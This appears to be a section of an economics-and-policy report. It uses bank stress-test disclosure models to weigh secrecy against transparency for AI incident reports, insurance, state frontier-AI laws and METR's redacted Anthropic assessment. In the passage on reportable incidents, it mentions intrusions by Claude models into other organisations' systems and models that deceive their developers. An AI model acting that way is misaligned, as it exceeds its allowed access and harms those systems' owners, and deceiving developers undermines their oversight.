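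### How much should a bank regulator publish?

A regulator that knows more than the market can also choose how much to disclose. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate whether each bank could survive a severe downturn. Publishing everything might stop weak banks from sharing their risks with others, but during the crisis banks and investors were reluctant to trade without more information. The US Federal Reserve published its stress test results but kept secret the names of the banks that used its special lending programmes.

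Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, worked out when disclosure destroys risk-sharing and when risk-sharing depends on it. In their model, a bank owns an asset worth θ + ε, where θ is the part the regulator can forecast and ε is luck. If the bank ends up with cash of z, its payoff is

R(z) = z if z < 1, and z + r if z ≥ 1

The extra r might come from avoiding a run or from funding a profitable project. The bank can protect itself from bad luck by selling the asset before its value is known. Buyers pay the average asset value among all banks with the same public score, so a bank whose group averages at least 1 is sure to reach the threshold.

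Suppose there are three equally common kinds of bank, and no bank knows its own θ. The table shows how many kinds can make themselves safe by selling.

| Forecast values (θ) | Average | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Best disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 | 3, by publishing nothing |
| 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2, by giving 1.2 and 0.8 the same high score |

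In good times the regulator should disclose nothing, because any bank can sell at 1.1 and full disclosure would only expose the weakest. In bad times, if the regulator discloses nothing, every bank is offered 0.8, which is too low to help. The regulator then has to reveal enough to separate the weakest banks from the rest, but not so much that the strong banks no longer raise the price offered to the middle ones.

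To decide which weak banks deserve the high score, the regulator compares the benefit and cost of including each one:

Pr(ε < 1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

The ratio divides the chance that a bank would miss the threshold without selling by the shortfall that stronger banks in its group must make up. If luck follows a normal distribution, banks just below the threshold get the high score first. With some other distributions, rescuing the very weakest banks and leaving out those in the middle is better.

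More disclosure is needed when banks know their own θ, because a strong bank may refuse to sell at an average price. It will accept no less than θ − r × Pr(ε < 1 − θ), or 1 if that is higher. Suppose r is 0.5 and a bank with a θ of 1.4 has a 20 per cent chance of missing the threshold. It will not sell for less than 1.3, so it rejects an offer of 1.1. The other two kinds of bank average only 0.95, which is below the minimum of 1, so without disclosure no bank sells. Disclosing nothing was the best policy for these same banks when they knew no more than the buyers.

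The regulator must also keep its word. After a test, it would be tempted to give a failing bank a high score, and strong banks that expected this would stay out. Goldstein and Leitner assume that the regulator commits to its rule in advance. They suggest that a regulator that cannot commit could instead guarantee the payments or prove that each group is as strong as it claims.

A public safety grade for AI agents could work similarly. Owners of agents with the same grade would pay the same premium even if the agents differed somewhat in quality, so they would share the risk of having chosen a slightly worse one. But while a high score can save a weak bank from failing, it doesn't make a dangerous agent safer and may keep it in use for longer. Coarse grades are therefore suitable for setting premiums only if somebody who has seen the detailed results has already dealt with the agents that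 nobody should deploy.

### Why banks keep secrets

Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* that banks depend on this kind of ignorance. A deposit is useful as money because its value does not change with news about the bank's loans.

Their model has two savers, who arrive at different times. For example, each might arrive with 10 and urgently need 7 one period later. A firm needs 6 now for a project that will later pay either 16 or nothing, with equal probability. If the early saver buys the firm's shares, they have 4 left and must sell the shares to the late saver to raise the other 3. But the late saver is an expert who can already tell whether the project will fail. If it will, the shares are worthless and the early saver is 3 short.

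A bank can prevent this by hiding the details of the project. It takes the early saver's 10, lends 6 to the firm and keeps 4. When the late saver deposits another 10, the bank has 14. It pays the early saver 7 and keeps 7 for the late saver, so both can meet their needs even if the project fails. The bank can make the deposits worthwhile for both savers by offering them a share of the profits if the project succeeds.

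If the late saver can pay to investigate, the bank can keep the secret only by promising the early saver less, or lending less, so that investigating is not worth the cost. This is why Dang and colleagues expect banks to finance safe projects that outsiders find hard to evaluate, and stock markets to finance risky, transparent ones.

Dang and colleagues also assume that the bank cannot interpret the information it hides, so it isn't tempted to hide bad news for its own benefit. An AI developer usually can interpret its test results. Secrets also tend to leak. They cite research by Berger and Davies, who found that share prices eventually reflected bad results from confidential bank examinations. An insurer could similarly learn something about confidential AI tests by tracking what a developer withdraws, repairs or stops advertising.

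It is also not enough for a regulator to keep quiet if banks or developers can publish their own results. Goldstein and Leitner point out that a strong bank wants to prove its strength, even when everyone would have preferred beforehand to keep strong and weak banks grouped together. If the safest developers show their results to insurers, those that show nothing will look dangerous. To preserve the group, insurers would have to be banned from using even results that customers volunteer, and such a ban brings back the adverse selection that Oster and colleagues found.

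### Who receives reports about AI?

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models under which officials and the public receive different information. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who receives incident reports, and how soon | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Developers' safety frameworks and reports on new models. From 2027, the legislature and governor receive a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
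| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Similar frameworks and model reports. From 2028, state leaders receive a yearly anonymised report |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, within 72 hours | Frameworks, model reports and, from 2028, a short summary of each annual audit |

The incident reports are not public. California exempts them from its public records law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes a similar exemption in New York, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) covers the one in Illinois. California officials may share reports with other parts of the state government or with the federal government, but must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers may redact their published documents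 for the same reasons, which do not include insurance.

New York's shorter deadline is one of its main departures from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The difference could matter to victims. In our earlier example of a loss that became harder to undo each week, a warning had to arrive within about 1.8 to 2.6 weeks, depending on the victim's risk aversion, so a warning after fifteen days (about 2.1 weeks) would help some victims but reach others too late. However, these deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, or in New York from when it has reason to believe one occurred, and the report goes to a state office that need not tell the victims. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis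 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's version of this rule, and a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft describes Illinois's.

Most errors by AI agents would not reach these offices. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk, injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and any model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent costs a small firm $64,000, the loss is far below this level. The four intrusions by Claude models into other organisations' systems would probably not have been reportable either. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois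 Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that all three laws concentrate on the most severe harms and that none allows private individuals to sue under it.

The laws are therefore unlikely to destroy much of the insurance that small businesses can buy today. They matter more for a future mutual of AI developers, because a public record of each company's incidents could stop one from forming. Confidential reports avoid that problem, but they leave each developer knowing more about itself than the other members do. The mutual could ask applicants for copies, since exempting the reports from public records does not stop an insurer from making disclosure a condition of cover. New York's Department of Financial Services also regulates insurers, so the state will have to decide whether officials who supervise them may use what developers tell the AI office.

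The audits in Illinois come closest to a monitor that is precise for some people and coarse for others. From 2028, an independent auditor will examine each large developer every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor gets unredacted material, under security rules, and its pay cannot depend on the result. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the public gets only a "high-level summary", which the developer must post within 30 days. An insurer reading the summary might learn that a developer had passed but not by how much, like a buyer in Goldstein and Leitner's model. But the regulator in that model chooses its scores to preserve risk-sharing, and the Illinois law does not require auditors to do so.

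Companies may hire outside auditors sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Hiring an auditor does not settle who may read its findings. If only the company can, the audit may improve its decisions, but customers and insurers will learn little from it.

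### METR's redacted assessment

What the public knows about AI already depends heavily on restricted results. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

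Anthropic's stated reason for the redaction was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, but it concerns the other danger of public information, that it may speed up a race, rather than the effect on insurance. The redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell from the redacted version how much each consideration mattered.

Publishing the conclusion without the evidence is still much better than publishing neither. Policymakers learned that progress had sped up from an organisation that had seen the data. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report had also found that the company understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established this as well from the company's account alone. But everyone else now has to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

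### The case against secrecy

Outside checks are most useful when the insider is wrong. METR's reviewers, for example, thought that the public version of Anthropic's risk report made the company's monitoring look stronger than it was. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) lists market discipline and discipline of supervisors among the benefits of publishing stress tests, and reduced risk-sharing as a drawback. Supervisors can be careless too, and outsiders can notice that a regulator ignored a test only if they can see the test.

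California's SB 53 contains a partial safeguard. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore check later whether the stated reason was genuine. Whistleblowers provide another check, and the law treats protecting them as a main tool of transparency.

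Secrecy also leaves victims unwarned. In the example at the start of this section, the firms did not need a warning because the developer repaired the agent for them. But if the developer cannot or will not act, and a firm could withdraw its own agent at a cost of 32, secrecy would deprive each firm of the 15.23 it gains from a public monitor. Secrecy could save them at most 4, when they can do nothing useful with the news. Customers can also take precautions that a developer has not thought of, such as keeping an extra backup or checking one kind of payment by hand.

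A developer might also use the insurance argument to hide a problem it does not want to pay to fix. Suppose each firm has paid the developer 30 to repair whichever agent turns out to be dangerous, and only the developer sees the result. The repair costs 60. If the developer is liable for half of the loss of 64, it can save 28 by skipping the repair and paying 32 in compensation. Even if the firms share the rest of the loss equally, each ends up with 54, less than the 68 it would have had with no monitor and no repair service.

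Making the developer pay the whole loss would remove this temptation, because it would rather spend 60 on the repair than 64 on compensation. An auditor who sees the result and can insist on the repair would also remove it. Secrecy can help the firms only if one of these remedies is in place, which is hard to achieve while liability for AI harms is uncertain and audits are only beginning.

The insurance argument is also limited in time. News does not damage insurance that people already hold, so the argument at most supports delaying publication until customers have had a fair chance to buy policies that will still cover them after the news comes out. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous result secret indefinitely needs another reason, and should have to give it to somebody who has seen the result and does not profit from hiding it.
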